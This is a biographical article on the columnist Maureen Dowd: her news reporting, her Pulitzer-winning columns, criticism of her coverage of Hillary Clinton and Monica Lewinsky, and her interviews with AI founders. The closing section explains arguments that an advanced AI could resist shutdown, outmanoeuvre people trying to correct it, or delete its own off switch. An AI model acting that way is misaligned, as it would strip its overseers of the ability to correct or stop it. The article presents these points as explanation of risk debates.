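# Maureen Dowd: New York Times columnist and writer on the people who build AI

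## Her career from the Washington Star to the Times opinion page

Maureen Dowd (born January 14, 1952) is an American journalist who has written an op-ed column for *The New York Times* since 1995. An op-ed column is a regular, signed opinion article, separate from a newspaper's news reports and from its unsigned editorials, which give the paper's own view. Dowd won the Pulitzer Prize for commentary in 1999. She usually writes about politicians, but she also often writes about Hollywood and relations between men and women. Since the mid-2010s, she has also interviewed and written about the people who build artificial intelligence. She worked in news for about twenty years before starting the column, and the dispute over whether her work is reporting or opinion began during that time.

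### The Star, Time and the metropolitan desk

Dowd received a degree in English literature from Catholic University in Washington in 1973 and joined the *Washington Star*, the *Washington Post*'s rival, the next year. Her biography on the Pulitzer Prizes website calls her first job "editorial assistant", which was presumably the title. Other biographies say "dictationist", which fits the work Dowd describes in *Working from home has sounded the death knell of the bustling newsroom* (2023). She was a clerk on a shift that began at nine in the evening, and she typed the stories reporters phoned in, some of them from a Watergate trial, on a Royal typewriter with carbon paper.

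She told Kaufman (1992), for the magazine profile *Mo Knows*, that she came close to being fired from the job every day because she could not take a decent phone message. After two years she became a reporter, and for the next five she covered county news, the city and sports, including many stories about Virginia shopping malls. The *Star*'s editor, Jim Bellows, kept a place on the front page for the liveliest article, and Dowd said this gave her something to aim for. When the paper closed in 1981, she went to *Time* magazine, where she worked in Washington and New York and wrote for the Nation section. Kaufman found little of Dowd's later style in her *Time* articles and suspected that the magazine's rigid editing was the reason.

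Dowd joined the *Times* in October 1983. According to her Pulitzer biography, she started as a metropolitan reporter and moved to the Washington bureau in August 1986. Her bylines from 1983 support this account. Her publisher's author page, Penguin Random House's *Maureen Dowd*, gives 1986 as the year she moved to the paper, as a Washington correspondent, and omits her three years in New York. A. M. Rosenthal, then the executive editor, wanted to try out writers with more style, and Anna Quindlen, then deputy metropolitan editor, urged him to hire Dowd.

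The journalist Elon Green reread Dowd's early articles and asked her about them for The Awl's *Maureen Dowd, Cub Reporter*. Her first as a general assignment reporter was about a new computer science building at Columbia University. In it, Arno Penzias, a Nobel laureate in physics at Bell Laboratories, predicted that by 1986 the world would be making more microprocessors than McDonald's hamburgers. Six weeks later she published a much more substantial report on the Gay Men's Health Crisis, a New York organisation whose volunteers kept company with men dying of AIDS. The assignment called for perhaps two days' work, but Dowd took three weeks and wrote almost 3,000 words. The country had recorded 2,803 AIDS cases at the time. She described hospital staff so afraid of the patients that they let food trays pile up outside the doors. Two of the men she wrote about died before the article ran.

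Dowd remembers her editor, James Gleick, telling her long afterwards that her slowness had put her job at risk, but Gleick told Green that it never had. She also told Green that she often wished she had kept covering AIDS, at least part-time. Instead she moved towards politics, which she covered from odd angles. At the 1984 Democratic convention, while other reporters looked into the background of Geraldine Ferraro, the vice-presidential nominee, Dowd wrote a front-page article on the etiquette of Walter Mondale kissing his running mate, and used it to discuss the changing roles of men and women in politics. Later, in Washington, she went through the congressional garage during a House debate on trade to find out which members owned foreign cars.

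### The Biden report of 1987

Dowd's best-known news story appeared on September 12, 1987. Joe Biden, then a senator from Delaware, was running for the Democratic presidential nomination and was about to chair the Senate hearings on Robert Bork, President Reagan's nominee to the Supreme Court. Dowd reported that Biden had closed a debate at the Iowa State Fair with a speech by Neil Kinnock, the leader of Britain's Labour Party, without crediting him. In a passage quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The Veep and the Columnist*, she wrote that Biden had taken over the speech with "phrases, gestures and lyrical Welsh syntax intact".

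Kinnock had asked in a party broadcast why he was the first of his family "in a thousand generations" to get to university, and had pointed to ancestors who worked in coal mines. Biden asked the same question about himself and claimed coal-mining ancestors too. He later conceded that his forebears had included mining engineers but no miners, and that relatives on his mother's side had gone to college before him. The Anchorage Daily News' *Echoes of Biden's 1987 plagiarism scandal continue to reverberate* (2019) sets out a fair case in his defence. David Wilhelm, an Iowa campaign aide, had heard him credit Kinnock by name perhaps twenty times and thought he had simply forgotten. But the campaign was wrong to claim a single lapse, because the National Education Association, a teachers' union, had a second unattributed use on videotape.

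Dowd's two stories came from different tips. The first began with a videotape that set the Kinnock and Biden speeches side by side. John Sasso, who managed the rival campaign of Governor Michael Dukakis of Massachusetts, was behind the tape, and his colleague Paul Tully also gave a copy to the *Des Moines Register*. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Dukakis Admits Aides Triggered Biden's Quitting* (1987), Sasso gave the tape to selected reporters on condition that they keep his part secret. But the political analyst Bill Schneider recalls in *How I (inadvertently) helped Joe Biden ruin his first White House run* that it reached Dowd anonymously, so it is unclear whether she knew her source.

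Schneider is a better source for what Dowd did next. She tracked him down by telephone at an inn in the French countryside and asked how Biden might have got hold of the Kinnock broadcast. Schneider told her that he had shown it to Biden himself and that Biden had asked for a copy. The call mattered because a rival's side-by-side tape could show a resemblance but not that Biden had owned a copy of the broadcast.

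The second tip came from a Republican, Jeffrey Lord, who worked in the political affairs office of the Reagan White House. Earlier that year he had watched Biden address California Democrats on television and had recognised long passages of Robert Kennedy. When Biden's campaign called the Kinnock affair an oversight, Lord telephoned Dowd and walked his recordings of Kennedy's speeches over to the *Times* bureau. Her article of September 16 named him and described his job. Lord's *Reagan Speechwriter* reproduces part of it, including her statement that some of the people pointing out borrowed passages were partisans of other candidates. Readers could therefore take motive into account, at least in Lord's case. The *San Jose Mercury News* also had the Kennedy parallel, according to an Associated Press report in the Reagan Library's *Biden* (2020), a digitised folder of White House press clippings.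 The same report includes a detail in Biden's favour, that the text his staff handed out had credited Kennedy, though Biden left the credit out when he spoke.

Other journalists then found more serious problems. The *Washington Post* and CBS News reported that Biden had faced a plagiarism charge in law school, where he had used five pages of a law review article in a fifteen-page paper. *Newsweek* followed with a video of him overstating his academic record to a voter in New Hampshire. He withdrew on September 23, eleven days after the first report. Dowd's articles started the coverage, but they probably would not have ended the campaign alone. A week after Biden withdrew, Dukakis admitted where the tape had come from, and Sasso and Tully resigned. Sasso rejoined the campaign within a year, and the *Los Angeles Times* (1988) reported him saying then that he was sorry to have hurt Biden and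 his family.

In his 2007 memoir, Biden called Dowd a "talented young reporter". Five years after he dropped out, she told Kaufman that watching him do so had given her no pleasure as a journalist, and that she preferred stories that "tweak and amuse".

### From the news pages to opinion

Dowd covered the 1988 campaign and then the White House of George H. W. Bush. She told Kaufman that a reporter could predict more by following Bush's character and way of operating than by following his positions, because the positions (on abortion, for example) had changed. Her editors liked the results and, from 1991, gave her unusual freedom to leave the daily White House beat for other subjects.

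That October the Senate heard Anita Hill's accusation of sexual harassment against Clarence Thomas, another Supreme Court nominee, and Dowd filed eight front-page articles in nine days. One opened by describing Washington as a city "where men have always made the rules". The feminist writer Betty Friedan told the paper's executive editor that the coverage deserved a Pulitzer. A *Wall Street Journal* editorial complained that the *Times* had "turned its front page over to editorials by Maureen Dowd". Both were responding to Dowd's open statement of her own judgement in news articles. The *Journal* had a point about where that judgement appeared, whether or not one agrees with it. In 1992 Dowd was a Pulitzer finalist for national reporting.

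Anna Quindlen, who had helped bring Dowd to the Times, gave up her op-ed column there in 1994, according to Irish America's *Maureen Dowd* (1996), and Dowd took her place in January 1995. Dowd had already written a column called "On Washington" for the paper's Sunday magazine, and the new one was called "Liberties". Josh Marshall wrote in Talking Points Memo's *Bittersweet Nothing* (1999), a response to her Pulitzer, that by the spring of 1999 the column had become part of the New York and Washington zeitgeist.

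Dowd won the Pulitzer Prize for ten columns from 1998 on President Clinton's affair with Monica Lewinsky, a White House intern. The citation on the Pulitzer site calls them "fresh and insightful". The University of Galway's biography, *Maureen Dowd*, gives a different, sharper wording that mentions "hypocrisies". Dowd also won the Damon Runyon Award for contributions to journalism in 2000 and received an honorary doctorate from Galway in 2012.

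### Three books, a magazine post and a second degree

Dowd's first book, *Bushworld: Enter at Your Own Risk* (2004), collects her columns on George W. Bush's presidency and centres on the Iraq war. She uses the same method on him that she had used on his father. She presents the war as partly a family drama in which Bush wanted to outdo his father, who had left Saddam Hussein in power in 1991, and older men such as Dick Cheney and Donald Rumsfeld used that wish to steer him towards an invasion they already favoured. "Bushworld" is her name for the closed reality in which, she argues, these officials came to believe their own account of events. Columns written week by week can make this theory about motives vivid, but they cannot prove it.

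*Are Men Necessary? When Sexes Collide* (2005) is more of a continuous argument, although it too draws on her columns. Dowd had expected the women's movement to lead to easy equality. Instead, she argues, courtship had drifted back towards older rules by the early 2000s, with women playing down their success and men preferring wives who earned less and challenged them less. The book also covers dating manuals, cosmetic surgery, the slow decay of the Y chromosome and the Clintons' marriage. Much of the evidence is anecdotal, and some of the research is weaker than it looks. Dowd cites a British finding that a higher IQ lowered a woman's chances of marrying and raised a man's, but the study was of Scots born in 1921, so it is poor evidence about women who were single in 2005.

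With *The Year of Voting Dangerously: The Derangement of American Politics* (2016) she returned to collected columns, this time on the contest between Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton, with earlier pieces on the Clintons, the Bushes and Barack Obama for background. Her argument is again one about character. Two candidates whom large numbers of voters disliked had brought their private weaknesses into public life, Trump his hunger for attention and Clinton her secrecy. The book came out some weeks before the election, so its readings of both candidates are forecasts of a kind. (A fourth book, *Notorious*, collects profiles.)

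For years, Dowd wrote for magazines alongside her column. According to *Maureen Dowd*, a 2014 biography from Advertising Week, she had written for *Vanity Fair*, *Rolling Stone*, *GQ* and *Sports Illustrated*, among others, and had covered seven presidential campaigns. In August 2014 the *Times* announced that she would also become a staff writer for its magazine. Her first article in that role appeared more than a year later.

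In the summer of 2015 Dowd wrote about Biden again, reporting that his son Beau, who had died of brain cancer in May, had tried during his illness to make his father promise to run for president. Biden later objected in an interview to "Hollywood-esque" accounts of a deathbed plea, without mentioning Dowd. The *Times* then had a public editor, Margaret Sullivan, who judged its journalism independently and in print, and she took up the dispute. Poynter (2015) reported that Sullivan rejected the idea that Dowd had made the story up. The deathbed scene came from a later *Times* news story by another reporter, not from Dowd's column. Sullivan criticised that story's version, in which Beau urged his father to run as he "lay dying".

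In 2023, fifty years after her first degree, Dowd completed a master's in English literature at Columbia. In *Strangely enough, the humanities are faltering*, the historian John Fea (2023) quotes the column in which she reported the degree and defended the study of literature, with Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* as her example.

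## How her columns and profiles work, and where they fail

Dowd usually starts from a powerful person's character. She gives the person a nickname, explains them through a film, play or book, and draws a political judgement from the comparison. She called George W. Bush "W", Dick Cheney "Big Time" and Barack Obama "Spock" or "Barry". Bush nicknamed her "Cobra". In a 2006 video debate for the *Times*, she suggested that *Mean Girls*, a comedy about high-school cliques, could explain how North Korea's government was behaving.

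She works this way because she thinks presidents' temperaments affect how they govern. Standring's *Columnists Honor Maureen Dowd of the New York Times* gives the full text of a speech Dowd made in 2017, when the National Society of Newspaper Columnists honoured her for lifetime achievement. In it she recalled that Lyndon Johnson's aides used to argue over whether he was a manic-depressive or a paranoid, and that Richard Nixon got drunk and talked to the White House portraits. She had covered the elder Bush on the same principle. The idea is reasonable, and it leads to predictions, so her record can count for or against it.

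### A prize-winning column, step by step

The Pulitzer Prizes website reproduces ten of her columns, including one from September 13, 1998. Kenneth Starr, the independent counsel investigating President Clinton, had just delivered his report on the Lewinsky affair. Dowd opened with her verdict that Clinton "must not lose his job" over it.

Dowd wrote that Clinton fancied himself another John Kennedy, but that Kennedy's affairs at least had style, while Clinton's were "cheesy and depressing". She called Starr "Reverend Starr" and Lewinsky the president's "little pizza girl". She compared Starr's 445-page report to a novel by Harold Robbins, who wrote racy best-sellers, and said its dialogue was so trite that it made *Titanic* look profound. She had a reason to pick that film, because the report mentioned a mushy note to Clinton that *Titanic* had inspired Lewinsky to write. She compared Lewinsky,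 after Clinton lost interest, to the vengeful lover Glenn Close plays in *Fatal Attraction*. Between these comparisons Dowd mostly quoted the report, including details such as the frog figurine Lewinsky gave Clinton and the list of jobs she wanted. She concluded that there were grounds for divorce but not for impeachment.

The column is funny and full of evidence, but the argument for its conclusion is weak. Dowd's main reason for keeping Clinton in office was that the affair was "the most tired story ever told", which is a literary objection. She did not discuss whether he had lied under oath, so the column gave readers who thought perjury impeachable no reason to change their minds.

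Three days later she made much better use of the same report. She began with a footnote containing Clinton's grand jury testimony that the truth of his lawyer's statement depended on what "is" meant. Laws consist of words, she argued, so a president who strips words of their meaning makes it harder for himself to govern. She proposed 28 months of community service. This column does connect the trait to a political consequence, and its evidence is Clinton's own testimony. The September 23 column, which contains no open argument, describes in the style of an erotic novel a powerful man who cannot stop thinking about Lewinsky's underwear. Only the last sentence identifies him as Starr.

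*Not suitable for children*, an appreciation on the Pulitzer Prizes site, praises her crisp prose and credits her, as a woman, with more authority on this story than any male columnist had. Her critics have mostly disputed how she used that authority.

### Profiles and access

For a long profile of one person, Dowd interviews the subject and people around them, which gives her more to go on than when she judges a president from a distance. Her account of Donald Trump in the 2017 speech shows how she uses this material. In 1999 she went with him to Miami while he was considering a run for president, and asked why on earth anyone would vote for him. He answered that he got the highest ratings on Larry King's television show. He also cited how many magazine covers his girlfriend Melania had been on and how many men had made passes at her.

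Dowd called this habit "ego arithmetic" and found more of it in Trump Tower, where the lift buttons go up to 68 although the building has 58 floors. She interviewed Trump in his office, among hundreds of framed magazine covers showing him, and came away with the image of an infinity mirror, which she later applied to his White House. These details are good evidence of what Trump values, since most of them came from him. She also reported that a creator of *Game of Thrones* likened him to Hodor, a giant who can say only his own name, but that comparison is just a joke.

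Interviews also require good relations with powerful people, and in 2014 that caused Dowd trouble. In March she quoted Amy Pascal, co-chairman of Sony Pictures, in a column about men's dominance of the film industry. In December BuzzFeed reported on leaked Sony emails which suggested that Dowd had promised to show the draft to Pascal's husband, Bernard Weinraub, before publication. The column was so favorable to Pascal that she and Dowd exchanged compliments by email afterwards. Dowd and Weinraub both denied that he received the draft. Margaret Sullivan, then the paper's public editor, called the tone of the emails "undeniably gushy" but did not think Dowd had done "anything unethical". That seems right on the evidence, though it is fair to wonder how hard Dowd could have been on Pascal if the column had called for it.

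### The columns on Hillary Clinton

In June 2008, after Hillary Clinton had lost the Democratic nomination to Obama, an earlier public editor, Clark Hoyt, examined readers' complaints that the *Times*' coverage of her was sexist. According to Liz Cox Barrett in the Columbia Journalism Review, Hoyt took advice from Kathleen Hall Jamieson, a professor, and concluded that the news articles had done reasonably well but that Dowd "went over the top", attacking Clinton in gender-heavy terms in 28 of her 44 columns since January 1. He objected to images of Clinton as a 50-foot woman with a suffocating embrace, a scheming woman from a film noir and a victim dependent on her husband. Jessica Ritchie argued in *Feminist Media Studies* in 2013 that portrayals such as Dowd's comparison of Clinton to the Terminator made a woman's bid for the presidency look unnatural.

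Dowd replied that she had always twisted gender stereotypes to make readers notice how differently they view men and women. She said Hoyt was asking her to handle Clinton "with kid gloves", even though she had written about male candidates for years the way she wrote about Clinton. She added that nobody had objected to similar images of men in seven presidential campaigns. This was wrong, because Barrett had objected to the habit the previous November, and Holden (2008), in *Responding to critics, Dowd reportedly falsely claimed "nobody had objected"*, pointed to many other complaints about how she feminised male Democrats.

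Barrett thought Hoyt had been too easy on Dowd by concentrating on Clinton, because the technique was the problem no matter whom Dowd used it on. She showed that Dowd had called Clinton a "debate dominatrix" and a "control freak" in 2007, and had used nearly the same words for Elizabeth Dole, a Republican, around 1999. This supports Dowd's claim to be consistent, but the repetition also makes her seem less witty.

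She was less consistent with men. The liberal advocacy group Media Matters reviewed her columns from the start of 2007 and found, in a summary printed by the conservative magazine National Review, that she had often portrayed Obama and John Edwards as feminine, had rarely done so with Republicans and had never done so with John McCain. If she meant to expose the stereotypes, it is hard to see why she applied them so much more to Democrats. During the 2000 campaign she had written that Al Gore was so feminised and ecologically correct that he was "practically lactating". She later told an interviewer that she had only been teasing him, and that his ideas were right but he was sometimes pompous in presenting them.

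Gail Collins, a fellow columnist and former editorial page editor, defended Dowd in a letter to Hoyt that National Review also printed. Collins wrote that supporters of many candidates in both parties had found Dowd's columns offensive, and that the *Times* paid Dowd for her sharp wit. She worried that Hoyt wanted all the columnists to tone things down. Collins was right that offensive columns are not necessarily unfair, but she did not address the gendered language, which was Hoyt's subject.

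Dowd also criticized Clinton on grounds that did not depend on gender. Dowd (2008) argued in *Clinton Presents A Flawed Test Case For Women* that Clinton had shown poor judgement as first lady, had not led on important issues in the Senate and voted on Iraq with her own political viability in mind. "If Hillary fails," she concluded, "it will be her failure, not ours."

The figure most often cited against her comes from Media Matters' *The Numbers Behind Maureen Dowd's 21-Year Long Campaign Against Hillary Clinton* (2014). The group found 195 Dowd pieces since November 1993 with significant mentions of Clinton and rated 141 (72%) negative, 39 neutral and 15 positive. It checked each piece for 16 negative themes in five categories. The most common was that Clinton was hungry for power, in 51 columns, and the least common was that she was unlikeable, in nine. The group also found that Dowd had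 compared Clinton to nearly 40 figures and works from film, television and books, including Godzilla, Scarlett O'Hara and the Snow Queen from *Frozen*. A few of the comparisons, such as the one to Wonder Woman, were flattering.

Media Matters' coding has problems. It used 16 negative categories and no positive ones, and one of the 16, "Hillary acts tough", could be a compliment. Media Matters reported no check on whether two readers would have rated the same column alike. BuzzFeed News' *Here's What You Learn From Reading 20 Years Worth Of Maureen Dowd* (2014) noted that the group's head, David Brock, was a Clinton ally who also ran Correct the Record, an organisation for defending Clinton against partisan attacks.

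Even so, the broad result is believable, and an update, Media Matters' *Maureen Dowd Starts 2016 With Return To Anti-Clinton Crusade* (2016), put the share at 159 of 212, or 75%. The count cannot establish that Dowd singled Clinton out. Showing that would require coding her columns on Bill Clinton, Bush and Trump in the same way, and she was seldom kind to them either.

In August 2020, Dowd, who had covered Geraldine Ferraro's campaign in 1984, wrote that the Mondale–Ferraro ticket was the last time a man and a woman had run together for the Democrats. She had forgotten that Clinton had run with Tim Kaine in 2016. Clinton got back at her by suggesting that she had eaten "too much pot brownie" before writing, a reference to Dowd's 2014 column about a bad night after eating a cannabis chocolate bar. The *Times* corrected the 2020 column to say that no male Democratic nominee had chosen a woman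 as his running mate since 1984.

### The columns on Monica Lewinsky

In a 2017 study of how the mainstream press shamed Lewinsky in sexual terms, Tracy Everbach found that Dowd, who wrote about Lewinsky at length, had repeatedly "mocked and disparaged her". *Clinton, Trump, and Sexual Assault*, a paper on press coverage of the two presidents, cites Everbach to support the prevailing scholarly view that the press favoured Clinton's side of the story. It also cautions that the studies behind that view are few and often qualitative. Everbach's finding is therefore best checked against the columns themselves.

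Dowd's columns on Lewinsky change a good deal over the year. She began on Lewinsky's side, as the Star Tribune (2014) recalled. In the prize-winning column of January 28, she accused the White House of deciding whether to paint Lewinsky as "a friendly fantasist or a malicious stalker". She also accused Hillary Clinton and Democratic women in Congress of sacrificing one young woman to get better child care for the rest. By August 23, Dowd was herself comparing Lewinsky to the Glenn Close character who stalks a married man. She added that Lewinsky was "not a stalker", but the comparison had already suggested she was, and Dowd used it again in September.

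Other columns were crueller. Brown Political Review's *Fighting Bullies and Rebuilding an Image* repeats examples that Amanda Hess of *Slate* collected. In one, Dowd called Lewinsky "too tubby" for the high-school in-crowd, and in another she joked that the only thing Lewinsky had immunity from was brains.

Dowd defended the coverage in the last of the ten prize-winning columns, on November 18, after *New York* magazine had included her picture among the mug shots for its cover story "Impeach the Media". Polls showed that the public was sick of the scandal, and she said she was too. But she argued that reporters have a duty to look into a president's lies regardless of public opinion, because the next cover-up might be about "life and death". This is a good defence of reporting on Clinton, but it doesn't justify jokes about an intern's weight.

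In 2017 Dowd praised the #MeToo movement and described the women in Clinton's scandals as "smeared and pushed aside". The Daily Beast's *Maureen Dowd Praises MeToo* responded that the news media had done much of the smearing and that Dowd had been "a gleeful participant". The criticism is fair about her later columns but leaves out what she wrote in January 1998.

### "Donald the Dove, Hillary the Hawk"

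Foreign policy is a harder test of the method, because a judgement about how a leader will use force can turn out wrong. In the Columbia Journalism Review in 2008, Zachary Roth revisited a November 1997 column in which Dowd worried that Bill Clinton wore "chi-chi cobalt blue shirts" and that his defence secretary had styled hair. She recalled that the elder Bush's team, including Cheney, "gave the impression of command". Roth wrote that the younger Bush's team was supposed to restore that impression, and that its foreign policy was a disaster. In her 2017 speech, Dowd said that reporters had been slow to see how dangerous Cheney was, partly because he had the deep, reassuring voice of a headmaster.

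In "Donald the Dove, Hillary the Hawk", published on April 30, 2016, Dowd again judged leaders by their manner. *The New York Times' New Myth*, from Media Matters, quotes the column at length. Dowd argued that the candidates had swapped their parties' usual roles on some foreign policy issues, and that Trump seemed in some ways "less macho" than Clinton. As evidence, she cited his tender ego, his "pouty tweets" and his obsession with hand sanitiser, and described Clinton as so combat-hardened that her staff called her "the Warrior". Her one substantial point was that Trump had thought the invasion of Iraq "a stupid idea".

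There was no record of Trump opposing the invasion of Iraq before it began. When the radio host Howard Stern asked him in September 2002 whether he favoured invading, he answered, "Yeah, I guess so." A day into the war he told Fox News that it looked like "a tremendous success from a military standpoint". BuzzFeed had published both remarks in February 2016, more than two months before Dowd's column. Media Matters also listed his 2011 call for intervention in Libya, his talk in March 2016 of sending 20,000 to 30,000 troops against the Islamic State group, and his refusal to rule out using nuclear weapons. The day after the column appeared, a Fox interviewer asked Trump whether he would be the dove in the race. He said no, he would be "much tougher" than Hillary Clinton.

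Parton (2016), in *Donald Trump is an imperialist thug*, attributed the mistake to Dowd's habit of seeing politics as a contest between macho men, effeminate boys and masculine girls. That is probably right, since a man can be fussy without being peaceful.

The argument was stronger on Clinton. Mark Landler, a *Times* White House correspondent, had reported in detail on her support for intervention and called her the last true hawk in the race. Preble (2016), in *Clinton's Road to the White House Paved with War*, thought Landler's article deserved more attention than it got. Sokolsky and Shapiro (2016), in *Why Hillary Clinton Wouldn’t Be a Foreign Policy Hawk as President*, disagreed. They expected her to find few places where force would make a difference, and to suffer serious political damage at home if she used it. Clinton lost the election, so their prediction could not be tested.

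Trump now has a long record on foreign policy. In January 2018 Daniel Drezner, a professor of international politics at Tufts University, wrote in *The Washington Post* that Trump's foreign policy was plainly hawkish. He wished that anyone who had predicted a more dovish president would stop talking about foreign policy "for a good long while". Dowd's defenders could answer that Trump ended his first term without taking the country into a new armed conflict, the first president since Jimmy Carter to do so. Chatham House's *Trump, the polls, and the war with Iran* (2026) accepts that point but also describes how he attacked Iran in his second term after promising voters that he would stop wars and not start them.

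Dowd held on to some of her 2016 view for years. *Maureen Dowd Compares Donald Trump and George W. Bush*, a post on a City University of New York blog, quotes a column she wrote while John Bolton was Trump's national security adviser. She wrote that only Trump could save the country from Bolton's belligerence over Iran, and added, "How screwed up is that?" After the war with Iran began, according to Raw Story's *'Gordian knot'* (2026), her column that April likened Trump to the kidnappers in O. Henry's "The Ransom of Red Chief", whose captive torments them until they pay to give him back. She wrote that Trump had gone along with the case for attacking Iran made by Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister. She had explained George W. Bush's invasion of Iraq in much the same way in *Bushworld*.

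## How she came to report on Silicon Valley and AI

In 2016, Dowd was interviewing people in San Francisco who said they wanted to protect humanity from artificial intelligence. They talked a lot about superintelligence, AI that is far more capable than people at nearly every mental task. Existential risk from AI is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what people intend.

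In *If you're not worried about AI, time to take another look*, Dowd (2025) presented the argument that a superintelligence with the wrong aim could outmanoeuvre anyone who tried to correct it. She drew on two of the argument's best-known advocates, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president. They argued that advanced AI could release a lethal virus, deploy a robot army or pay people to do what it wanted. It would not need to hate anyone to cause harm. Soares told her that there are ways to succeed at tasks "that aren't the human way", and some of those ways could kill bystanders.

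Dowd usually asks whether AI has a kill switch, meaning a reliable way to shut it down. Building one is harder than it sounds and is partly an alignment problem, because a system will generally achieve less of its goal if someone turns it off, so resisting shutdown helps with almost any goal.

These ideas reached a wide public in 2014 and 2015, helped by Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. The public radio essay *Are We To Become Gods, The Destroyers Of Our World?* (WYPR, 2015) quotes the physicist Stephen Hawking's warning that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". It also quotes Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, calling AI probably "our biggest existential threat".

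### From Twitter to killer robots

Dowd's early technology columns expressed irritation more than alarm. Adweek's *Maureen Dowd Meets Twitter* recounts her trip to San Francisco in April 2009 to interview Evan Williams and Biz Stone, two of Twitter's founders. She told them she would rather be staked out in the Kalahari, covered in honey and eaten by ants than open an account. The week before, she had compared Google to Big Brother.

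Bloggers then found a Twitter account in her name with more than 5,000 followers, and some thought she was a hypocrite. A *New York Times* spokeswoman confirmed that the account was not hers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New York Times columnist Maureen Dowd's Twitter account isn't hers* (2009). Mark Milian, who wrote the article, thought that Williams and Stone had got the better of her anyway, and that her complaint about Twitter had come too late.

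Dowd traces her interest in AI to a later moment, when she noticed Musk saying "we're summoning the demon". "I'm Catholic," she told Todd Purdum, a former *Times* colleague, "so naturally I got right on that." They were speaking in KET's *Maureen Dowd and Todd Purdum*, a televised conversation from late 2025. Musk made the remark at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in October 2014, according to Truthdig's *In ‘Ex Machina,’ a Robo Babe Raises Powerful Questions*.

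Dowd was already writing about AI in July 2014, three months before the demon speech. In *Silicon Valley Sharknado*, Dowd (2014) cited an interview in which Musk said he invested in AI companies to "keep an eye" on them in case of "scary outcomes". She contrasted his worry with the optimism at Google, which had bought the British AI developer DeepMind in January. Ray Kurzweil, a director of engineering at Google, wanted AI to match human intelligence by 2029. Larry Page, one of Google's founders, predicted a "time of abundance" in which people would have more time for their families.

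The sceptic in that column was Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, whom Dowd interviewed. He told her that nobody knew how to make a machine think, and that what passed for an artificial brain was "a giant mash-up of real brains". Translation software, for example, matched phrases written by human translators, who were not paid for them. Lanier concluded that engineers could not build a brain because they did not understand how brains work. Dowd agreed with him and ended the column by describing Silicon Valley as "siphoning and pilfering human intelligence".

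Lanier's point about unpaid human work has held up well, but his doubts about what engineers could build without understanding the brain have not. Twelve years later, in *Many close to AI’s recent developments are leaving*, Dowd (2026) quoted Matt Shumer, a technology executive, as saying that he would leave AI to work for four hours and return to find technical work done better than he could have done it.

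In April 2015 she wrote about *Ex Machina*, a film about Ava, a nearly human robot. "Are women necessary?" she asked. "Not with Ava around." The line plays on the title of her 2005 book. *Are women necessary?*, an article on the film, notes that the distributor used the line in a trailer. She was still approaching AI through subjects she already knew, here films and the sexes.

### The interviews of 2016 and 2017

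Dowd has since described her reporting in Silicon Valley several times, usually in a few sentences. *Fast Times at West Wing High* (Picciano, 2025) reprints a column in which she remembers driving around in 2017 "talking to tech gods for a magazine piece" and trying to work out whether AI would be friend or foe. In another column, she says she visited OpenAI in 2016. The magazine piece was in print by late March 2017, so the reporting probably began in 2016 and ended in early 2017.

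OpenAI was then a new nonprofit research organisation in a makeshift San Francisco office. In *OpenAI, Elon Musk (who's the good guy), and the coming apocalypse*, Dowd says she interviewed four of its founders there: Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, an engineer whom Musk had lured from Google. They presented themselves, she writes, as humanity's "Praetorian guard" against runaway AI and the people who might misuse it. The original Praetorians protected Roman emperors but also murdered some of them. Sutskever told her, "We are explicitly not trying to enrich ourselves." Brockman said it was not enough to make the technology and "toss it over the fence" for the world to deal with.

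That column appeared in December 2023, soon after OpenAI's board fired and reinstated Altman. By then the company had a for-profit business, and Dowd clearly picked the quotations to contrast with it. They are still good evidence of how the founders described themselves in 2016. But Sutskever was talking about motives, and in his denial he did not say how OpenAI would pay for its research if donations ran short.

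Earlier the same year, Dowd (2023) gave a much gloomier account of the same trip in *ChatGPT opens a Pandora's box of existential fears*. The column also ran as *A.I.: Actually Insipid Until It's Actively Insidious*, and in that version Dowd says she "realized that we are doomed" when she interviewed OpenAI's founders and other technologists. She explains that the men building the new world saw ordinary people as VCRs. The accounts are compatible if the other technologists alarmed her more than OpenAI's founders did. It would be a mistake to read too much into "doomed", though, because she spends most of the column getting ChatGPT to imitate Shakespeare and write her love poems.

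The quotation Dowd has used most comes from her interview with Musk, which she dates to 2017. He told her that humanity's fate depended on not letting technology and government elites hide the algorithms and keep them to themselves. "It's great when the emperor is Marcus Aurelius," he said, but less so when the emperor is Caligula. Romans could not choose whether their next emperor would be a philosopher like Marcus Aurelius or someone known for cruelty, like Caligula. Dowd repeated the line in 2023 and again in 2026, when she added that Trump was no Marcus Aurelius.

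Musk was talking here about who controls AI, not whether anyone can control it. A perfectly aligned system would carry out its owner's intentions, which would be dangerous if the owner were someone like Caligula. The obvious remedy is to spread the technology widely, but the drawback is that a system thousands of people have copied is very hard to switch off. Dowd raises both worries in her columns, often in the same paragraph, without saying that the remedy for one may make the other worse.

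She also met Yudkowsky in 2017. In the 2025 column, Dowd briefly describes him as a highly regarded expert who was studying how to make AI "want to keep an off switch" once it began modifying itself. Self-modification makes this difficult because a system able to rewrite its own code could remove a switch that engineers had built in, so the system would have to preserve the switch through every revision. By 2025 Yudkowsky thought the world needed more drastic measures.

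Some of the technologists were cheerful about the future and others were wary, but in the column that Picciano reprints, they shared a lack of interest in Washington, where politicians "merely passed laws". That must have been new to a reporter who had spent thirty years among people desperate for office. But she looked for the same things in them that she looks for in presidents. She told Purdum, in the KET conversation, that she likes to catch people "at the very height of their power" and see whether they use it for good or evil.

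### The *Vanity Fair* article

This reporting led to "Elon Musk's Billion-Dollar Crusade to Stop the A.I. Apocalypse", which *Vanity Fair* published in March 2017. The description here is second-hand, based on Dowd's later columns and remarks and on other people's writing about the article.

She told Purdum that the story was mostly about Musk and Altman. To write it, she asked as many "tech geniuses" as she could find to explain AI to her. She said she did not understand technology herself and wanted to tell other laypeople what was coming. This was a sensible way to learn a hard subject quickly, but many of the people teaching her had money or reputations at stake. The word "crusade" in the title probably came from Musk's circle, since she says in a later profile that his friends used the phrase "Elon's crusade" for his campaign to work out safety features before AI became smarter than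 people.

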